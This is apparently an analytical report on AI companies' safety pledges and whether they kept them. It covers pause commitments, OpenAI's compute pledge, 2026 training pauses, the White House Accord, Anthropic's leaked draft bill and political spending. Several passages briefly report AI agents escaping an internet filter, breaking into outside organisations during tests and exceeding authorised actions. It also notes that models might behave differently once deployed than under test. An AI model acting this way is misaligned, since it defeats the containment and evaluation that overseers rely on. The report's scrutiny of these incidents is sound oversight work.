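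Those grades mostly measure how good a company's practices are, so a company can get an F without breaking a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, and these four were among them.

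This finding deserves more trust than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. The grades depend on the judgement of seven people, several of whom campaign for stricter rules, and on company reports that the institute could not verify. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

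The evidence also stops in early June. It therefore leaves out the attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses that followed.

### What came of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. As written, this was a much stronger promise than anything in the White House commitments.

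Many signatories missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. More companies signed later, and in November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework.

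In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, but that doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most also reserved the right to decide later whether to act, using phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, so a company could keep its pledge without ever pausing.

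Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework. Detecting this would require someone to check the company's internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews of this kind and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had already promised to commission them.

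### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The work would take four years, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead it.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

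The people who spoke to Fortune were not sure how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the original computing power every year, a twentieth every year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The pledge also covered only the computing power "secured by then", so OpenAI could have kept it while devoting a shrinking share of its resources to the problem. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 1,600 units by 2027, and the promised 20 would be 1.25% of the total.

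On the available evidence, OpenAI dropped its 2023 computing pledge within a year. Unlike most statements, the pledge named an act and a rough deadline, but outsiders couldn't count the chips or enforce it. OpenAI might say that other teams do similar work and that the pledge's four years don't end until July 2027. It would have to give figures to support that defence, and in 2023 it didn't say how it would report them.

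Wang and colleagues' scoring did not count OpenAI's dropped superalignment pledge, because it was not one of the White House commitments. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research during the same period. A company can therefore score well on a list of general promises while dropping a more expensive one that isn't on the list.

### The pause that Anthropic took back

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The promise applied whatever its competitors did, except in extreme emergencies.

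Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead, but it would not have to stop if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic also moved many of the stricter measures into a list of "recommendations for industry-wide safety", which, as the Future of Life Institute notes, the company does not commit to following on its own.

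Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, it argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, it had hoped in 2023 that governments would turn such policies into law, but politics had since moved towards competition and growth. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to be bound alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

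The first reason is serious, because a pause that left the world just as exposed to a competitor's model would harm Anthropic's customers and staff without protecting anybody. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It could not have known then whether other companies and governments would follow its example, so its second reason is better evidence that circumstances had changed.

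The new version is weaker in some respects, but it added regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and outside review of some of them. The index's reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry, but one of them wrote that the company's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had made the strictest pledge, and it showed other companies that it could openly withdraw one and stay at the top of the safety rankings.

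### Pauses and delays in 2026

Six months later, companies did stop some work. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release, so OpenAI appears to have kept this pledge.

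More pauses followed. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, and began releasing Astra on September 3. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

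On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Delaying a finished product costs a company sales, so the delay is stronger evidence of restraint than a blog post. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, and another escape would have badly damaged OpenAI too.

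Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that August, after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On November 30 Amodei revealed that the company had since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. According to Lotz, he said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision.

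Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, a sacrifice that version 3.0 did not clearly require. This suggests that a company can drop a pledge and still act cautiously, although outsiders then cannot predict when it will do so.

Anthropic gives up much less progress by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. By the formula given earlier, the wait would set Anthropic back one week if the new model doubled the speed of research, and nearly 13 days if it sped research up tenfold. Anthropic describes the rule as experimental. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do.

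Outsiders can check some of these cases much better than others.

| Case | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | That the team no longer exists, and what former staff say | How much computing power the research received |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | The wording before and after February 2026 | Whether Anthropic would ever have paused |
| OpenAI's training pauses | When it announced them and when new models appeared | Which work stopped, and for how long |
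| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether customers can buy the model | The test results and the reasons |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Very little without the original schedule | That it had planned to start earlier |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Very little without access to its research records | When training ended and research use began |

Embedded evaluators could fill in much of the last column if they saw training schedules and computing records and were free to publish what they found. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Until these evaluators report, the best evidence for the pauses is the companies' own account, which the companies also use in their public advocacy. Grande (2026) reports that, on the day Amodei published his essay, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their recent pauses while calling for tighter rules.

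### What the White House Accord asks for

The six signatories of the September accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). When they met President Trump, they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices and to give a board committee a role in oversight, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

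The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that openly changed its mind about hiring an auditor would probably face nothing worse than criticism.

On October 4, Trump followed the accord by putting Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that, before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators and were discussing with Google the kind of standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July. It is therefore hard to attribute any of the companies' actions to the accord, which is the problem Bommasani raised about the 2023 commitments.

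Wang and colleagues concluded from those earlier commitments that a commitment should specify what counts as fulfilling it, suit the business of the company that makes it, and let the public check the result. The accord does little better than the earlier commitments on the first two points. A pledge to work with an auditor could mean a week of interviews or a year inside the company. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same document as companies that train frontier models.

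The promise of outside auditors could improve on the third, since the 2023 commitments created no way to monitor what companies did. But NPR found that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess, and sometimes have conflicts of interest. The science of testing is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. A model could therefore pass all of an honest auditor's tests and still behave differently once people use it.

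### Released by a rival's conduct

Clauses that tie one company's safeguards to what other companies do often weaken pledges. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. These conditions provide some protection, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

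Such clauses make the whole industry's safeguards depend on its least careful member. Suppose five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a safeguard if left to themselves. If their pledges are independent, four or five of them will probably keep it. If one company's failure releases all the others, the chance that every company remains bound is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

There is then a 41% chance that none of them has to keep the safeguard. That figure exaggerates the danger, because real clauses don't release everyone automatically, but it shows why a conditional promise protects less than it seems to.

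Standards can also slip gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the danger of a model by comparing it with competitors' models, reasoning that a new model adds little risk if criminals can already use a similar one. If each release were allowed to be up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already on sale, ten releases, each a small step, could raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

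The offers to pause that company leaders made in 2026 also depended on what rivals did. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of the leaders said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

Companies can also change a policy or set aside its results without any such clause. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement. When a delay costs more than the company expected, the people under pressure to release the model can often rewrite the policy themselves.

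### When is a revision legitimate?

Companies have a good argument for being free to revise their safety pledges. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be useful, or that agents in a training run would get onto the internet. A company that could not update its framework might waste effort on an obsolete danger while ignoring a new one. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation and the internal use of its models, and it would have been foolish to prevent that for the sake of consistency.

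This defence covers changes a company makes because it has learned more about the danger, but not those it makes because the promise has become burdensome. A pause pledge is useful because it binds the company when it would most like to continue. If the company can cancel the pledge then, the public has learned only what the company currently intends.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from retreat without a record of the changes. Anthropic did explain why it removed its pause pledge, but its main argument was about competitors rather than new evidence that its models were safer. The removal was therefore a retreat, though possibly a justified one.

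Companies could remain free to revise their safety pledges as they learn more, without being free to abandon them at will. They could strengthen a safeguard immediately but wait 90 days before weakening one, which would give an outside reviewer time to publish an opinion. An emergency exception could let them skip the wait if a safeguard itself turned out to be dangerous. California's disclosure rule is weaker because it gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version. By then, the developer could already have trained or released a model that the old framework would have stopped.

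## What companies say in public and what they pursue in private

Anyone can compare the old and new wording when a company rewrites a published pledge. But if the company tells colleagues or legislators something different from what it tells the public, outsiders find out only if a private document reaches them. Several such documents have become public, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A mismatch between a company's public statements and its private documents does not prove that anyone lied. The company may have changed its mind between the two, its staff may have disagreed, or the private document may be a negotiating position. Dates, authors and intended readers help to distinguish these explanations.

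### Sharing the science, for the time being

When OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

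OpenAI itself published this exchange in March 2024, days after Musk first sued, to show that he had known about the plan and agreed to it. The email is convincing on that point.

A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because she wanted to publish her work did not know that a founder expected its openness to end and valued it partly as a way to attract people like her. OpenAI told the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, about 27 months after the founder had expressed that expectation privately.

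In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training data. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share so much in its early years. He had expected since 2016 to share less, so at most he changed his mind about when to start. None of this broke the 2015 announcement, which set no time limit on the encouragement to publish.

### Brockman's notes to himself

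OpenAI's founders spent much of 2017 discussing whether to add a for-profit company, because they needed more money than donors were likely to give. Musk wanted control of it, and the talks failed in September. He told the others to leave or to carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

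In November 2017, Greg Brockman considered in his private notes what to tell Musk about OpenAI's nonprofit status. He wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public mission. He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The notes became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

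OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively, and that Musk himself had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company should be the next step. The second point is a good answer to the claim that the idea shocked him, but not to the narrower charge that his co-founders let him believe they had given it up.

Brockman's notes can be read in two ways. He may have been knowingly planning to deceive a donor, or he may have seen that a promise would become a lie if the plan changed and been warning himself not to make it. A single line is weak evidence of a settled plan, because people write things in a diary to find out whether they believe them. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, 16 months after the notes rather than three, and kept it under the nonprofit's control. The jury did not have to decide which reading was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

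### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that he favored creating a new agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Time had obtained them from the European Commission under freedom of information rules.

The main document was a paper OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, when lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake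 for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though it gave their developers some separate duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that the law had changed a great deal since. The dates at least partly support the idea that OpenAI changed its mind, because it wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony.

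The two positions are also more compatible than they look. Altman wanted licences for models above some threshold of capability. On May 22, 2023, OpenAI wrote that companies should be free to develop models below such a threshold without burdensome rules, and that the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was openly asking for strict rules on future models and light ones on the models it was already selling, which was convenient for the company.

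The hearing still gave a misleading picture. Viewers saw a chief executive asking to be regulated while his company was telling European officials which clauses it disliked. Two days after the May post, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. By the end of the week, he said the company had no plans to leave.

### Anthropic's draft bill

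The fullest record of what a company has pursued in private concerns Anthropic. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document marked "Privileged & Confidential" and last edited on September 29. Its findings section was empty, some penalties were left blank, and it did not mention Anthropic. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented the company's published proposals.

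The draft would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold ten times lower than California's. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. A stop would work as follows:

1. If an evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. Commerce prepares its own detailed case that the model is dangerous.
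3. Commerce petitions the federal district court in Washington, the only court that could order the stop.
4. If the judge agrees, the court suspends the model for an initial 45 days.

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, which are $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that these conditions exclude harms such as AI-powered fraud, as well as any disaster expected to hurt only a few people.

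Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, observed that the draft does not direct the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

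The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model before having to defend the decision. Anthropic's draft would keep the model in use during the legal dispute.

The draft would displace state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not state laws such as those on child safety and privacy. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts, and federal agencies other than Commerce, from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Commerce did not petition the court, the court would have no case to hear, and a state that thought its residents were in danger could not suspend the model itself.

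### Set beside the June framework

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which said Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". The full framework was stricter, requiring a federal regime that met or exceeded its strongest measures. Anthropic also wrote that without a strong federal law, states should keep "full authority to legislate".

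Preemption was not in itself a reversal for Anthropic. In June 2025 its CEO, Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, but he objected because Congress offered nothing in place of the state rules. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he was already willing to let a federal standard override state measures once Congress had passed one. Whether the company reversed its position depends on whether the draft met that condition.

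| | June framework | Draft of September 29 | Essay of November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a stop? | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
| Who orders it? | The government, with protections against abuse | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A government agency, by a defined process |
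| Who vouches for the evaluators? | Governments and industry set standards | The evaluators themselves | Government agencies do the testing or license others to do it |
| Can an agency update the rules? | Yearly review of who is covered, and perhaps wider powers | Hardly at all | It sets the capability thresholds and can lengthen the waiting period |
| What happens to state law? | Congress may override it only with an equally strong federal law | Federal law overrides state safety rules and state orders to stop a model | States may go further in most areas |

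On the first four rows, the draft was weaker than the framework it supposedly put into legal language. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass an inspection before anyone flies in them. He suggested that private evaluators could inspect the models if the government authorised and inspected the evaluators. Under the draft, an evaluator would only have to register with Commerce and certify itself. Amodei also listed four dangers that could justify blocking a model, including automated research that speeds up the other three. The draft lists only three, though Hashim says it has other provisions on automated research.

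Under the June standard, the draft should not have displaced any state safety law, as Alex Bores, a New York politician, argued within days of the leak. The spokesperson's statement that the draft represented the June proposals was true of the draft's subject and general outline, but it left out the condition that critics cared about most.

The draft contrasts more sharply with Amodei's call on September 12 for the whole industry to slow down. He thought regulating every American frontier company was "the most effective method of pacing", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, and he wanted rules to keep capabilities in balance with safety. The draft, which Anthropic last edited 17 days later, contained no waiting period and no way to slow a company whose models were improving faster than its safeguards, unless catastrophe was imminent.

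### How critics read it

Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad" in a post collected by Zvi Mowshowitz. Calvin said he was "viscerally angry" at multiple points. He thought the bill would protect people less than existing law does, because state courts can already order companies to stop dangerous conduct.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw the draft more favourably, calling it "pretty reasonable". He noted that other frontier developers had offered less, and thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. Hashim also praised its rules on company security. But Bullock thought unlicensed evaluators would compete to sell the least troublesome audit at the lowest price.

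Bullock also noticed that the powers Anthropic had weakened most in the draft, to write new rules and to order emergency stops, are the ones a president could most easily turn against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Zvi concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

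Fear of the president explains much of the draft, such as the provision that the judge owes Commerce no deference. But the president doesn't control state courts, so that fear doesn't explain why they should lose the power to suspend a model. Anthropic's commercial interest in dealing with only one authority is the simpler explanation.

The American Conservative makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei wants rules so burdensome that only rich companies can follow them. It reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which few start-ups could match. But the draft doesn't fit this theory well. It would let rivals limit their costs by hiring the cheapest auditor they could find, and its main duties would fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

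### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within a few days in a statement that Zvi reproduces most of. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft showed this to a few of them but left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn them into law.

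He took up four criticisms:

- *State law.* Some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation, so a workable proposal had to offer them something. But Anthropic would rewrite the clause to leave states a larger role, including in standards for evaluators.
- *Stopping a model.* The power to halt a model is substantial, and courts should guard against its abuse. The bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
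- *Thresholds.* The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law. It was probably time to reconsider them.
- *The summer's incidents.* The draft did reflect them. It let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release, and required companies to report when a model broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

The last point partly addresses Zvi's complaint that, with thresholds this high, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have triggered nothing. By Cimino's account, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, but the thresholds would still have made a stop unlikely, as under the FRONTIER Act.

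Cimino compared the court procedure to how American law handles urgent dangers at work. That comparison helps his critics, because under the Occupational Safety and Health Act a judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before the employer has received notice of the case. Zvi adds that workplace accidents are a poor guide to a technology whose mistakes may be permanent.

The most charitable explanation for the draft is that Anthropic was bargaining. This has some merit, since a bill has to pass to protect anyone and Republicans still controlled Congress in October. But negotiators usually ask for more than they expect to get. Anthropic started from terms close to those of the FRONTIER Act, itself a compromise, and on several points it asked for weaker ones. Legislators who wanted weaker rules would have bargained down from there.

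A change of mind doesn't fit the dates well either, because Amodei's stronger words came first. Slow drafting may explain part of the gap, since seventeen days is not long to turn an essay into legislation, and Anthropic could have sent the old text while it worked on a new one. The policy staff may also have had different aims from their chief executive, though neither the draft nor Cimino's reply shows whether Amodei had read the draft.

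The draft shows that Anthropic's requests to Congress in September fell well short of Amodei's essay, even while he was describing the danger as urgent. Nothing here shows that he was lying. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company admitted its language on preemption was "not precise enough". Anthropic might have discovered this without the leak, but Congress could have acted on the earlier version first.

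### What changed on November 30

Amodei's second essay on pacing changed Anthropic's public position on almost every disputed point. Under the essay's principles, states could go further than federal law, evaluators could no longer certify themselves, and the government could block a model without proving that a catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic might have made these changes in response to its critics, the election results or its own stock market listing. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, which made a weak bill harder to pass and a strong one more likely. Anthropic had completed its listing 11 days earlier. The essay alone can't show which of these mattered.

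According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act by attaching them to its annual defence bill. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports all three as far as he knows them. They concern exports and chip security, and would mostly restrict China's access to computing power. Amodei argues that a longer lead over China would give American companies room to be careful. On safety at those companies, he offered principles rather than a bill. A new draft bill would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic's requests to Congress had changed along with its essays.

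### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations show which policies a company or its leaders will pay for. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections, which matched Anthropic's public position. The draft bill is less consistent with that gift, for the same reason it did not meet the June condition.

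Brockman and his wife, Anna, were among the largest donors on the other side. Federal filings for 2025 show that they gave about $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was also a major donor. Leading the Future wants a single national framework to replace state laws, and its first target was Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

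Brockman made these gifts personally, and his politics don't bind OpenAI, although both want federal rules to displace state rules on frontier safety. The gifts are harder to reconcile with the essay he signed with Altman in November 2026, which called for limits on superintelligence. Before signing it, he had helped to pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote one of the few American laws on frontier AI safety, and for the political movement of a U.S. president who rejects a slowdown. But he made the 2025 gifts before the attack on Hugging Face and may have changed his mind since, in which case his next donations should look different.

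Meta put $65 million into the midterms and then withdrew $25 million, leaving $40 million, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that Zvi quotes. Mark Zuckerberg has publicly argued for lighter rules, so Meta's spending is mostly consistent with its public position. It is worth checking what a committee kept and spent, because the sum that donors announce can be much larger.

Even the filings don't show everything companies give. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofit groups such as Public First Action generally don't have to. Anthropic's $20 million donation is public because Anthropic disclosed it, and another company could give as much to a similar group in secret. Federal committees also had until December 3 to report on the last weeks of the campaign, so totals published before then are incomplete.

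Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year promoting data centres in California. Federal lobbying reports list the amount spent and the bills discussed, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Without the leak, a reader of Anthropic's reports could have learned that it lobbied on AI safety, but not that its draft would stop state courts from suspending a model.

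### How much a statement should change your mind

Cheap talk deserves less weight than an expensive act, and a simple formula shows how much less. Suppose *s* is the chance you give to a company being sincere. A share *a* of sincere companies would do what this one has done, and so would a share *b* of insincere ones. After seeing the act, you should put the chance at:

new chance = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

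Start from even odds, so s is 0.5. A chief executive says that the public should control AGI. The statement is free, so 95% of sincere companies would make it, and so would 80% of insincere ones. The chance that this company is sincere rises to:

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400) ≈ 54%

Now suppose the company does something costly instead, such as supporting a law that would let a regulator stop its own best-selling model. Only 60% of sincere companies would go that far, and 10% of insincere ones:

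0.300 / (0.300 + 0.050) ≈ 86%

These inputs are invented. Nobody knows what share of AI companies is sincere, and "sincere" is too simple a word for an organisation of several thousand people. But the example shows that repeating the statement adds little to the 54%, because a company that would make it once insincerely would probably make it ten times.

Even an expensive act is also weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have reason to do it. Pausing a training run costs money, but if the company needs the time anyway to repair its security, it would pause even if it were insincere. In that case *b* might be 50% rather than 10%, and the chance of sincerity would rise only to about 55%. The voluntary delays of 2026 have the same problem, because several followed embarrassing incidents.

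### How private documents get out, and which ones don't

Most of the internal OpenAI records that are now public came out because Musk sued. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, and each then shows the court the ones that help its case. OpenAI released Sutskever's email because it embarrassed Musk, and Musk's lawyers used Brockman's notes because they embarrassed OpenAI. Neither side had reason to publish the thousands of routine messages in which what people wrote privately matched their public statements.

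Selection like this can make a document almost worthless as evidence, even if it is genuine. Suppose that 1% of a sincere company's documents look damning out of context, compared with 3% of an insincere company's. If you started from even odds and picked one document at random, and it was damning, the chance that the company was sincere would fall to 25%. But suppose a hostile lawyer reads 300 documents and shows you the worst. If the documents are independent, the chance of finding at least one damning line in a sincere company's files is:

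1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For the insincere company, the probability is nearly 100%, so seeing a damning line should lower your estimate that the company is sincere only from 50% to about 49%. These figures are also invented, and a confession of fraud should count for far more than an awkward phrase. It helps to ask how many documents the lawyer read to find this one.

Leaks have their own bias, because people who leak a document usually want to stop something. Politico credited its account of Anthropic's efforts to three people who knew about them. Still, the draft itself is better evidence than a diary entry, because it is the complete 37-page text that Anthropic wanted legislators to read, the company confirmed that it was genuine, and readers could judge it for themselves.

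The law also affects which documents become public. Time could ask the European Commission for OpenAI's paper because EU institutions must release many of their documents on request. The American equivalent, the Freedom of Information Act, does not cover Congress, so a company that sends a similar paper to a senator's office can expect it to stay private unless someone leaks it.

Staff can explain what a document meant, as Jan Leike did when he said publicly that his safety team had been short of computing power. But the people who speak out have often left unhappy, and colleagues who stayed may own shares that give them a reason to keep quiet.

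The public record is much fuller for some companies than for others. OpenAI began as a charity, quarrelled with a rich founder and went through a trial. Nobody has forced Google DeepMind to open its files on AGI in the same way. The number of embarrassing documents that have come out about a company therefore mostly reflects how often people have sued it or leaked from it.

A company can also open its records voluntarily. Weeks before Amodei's November essay, researchers from METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and it became public because Anthropic had invited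 the researchers in. A company that expected a worse result could have refused them access.
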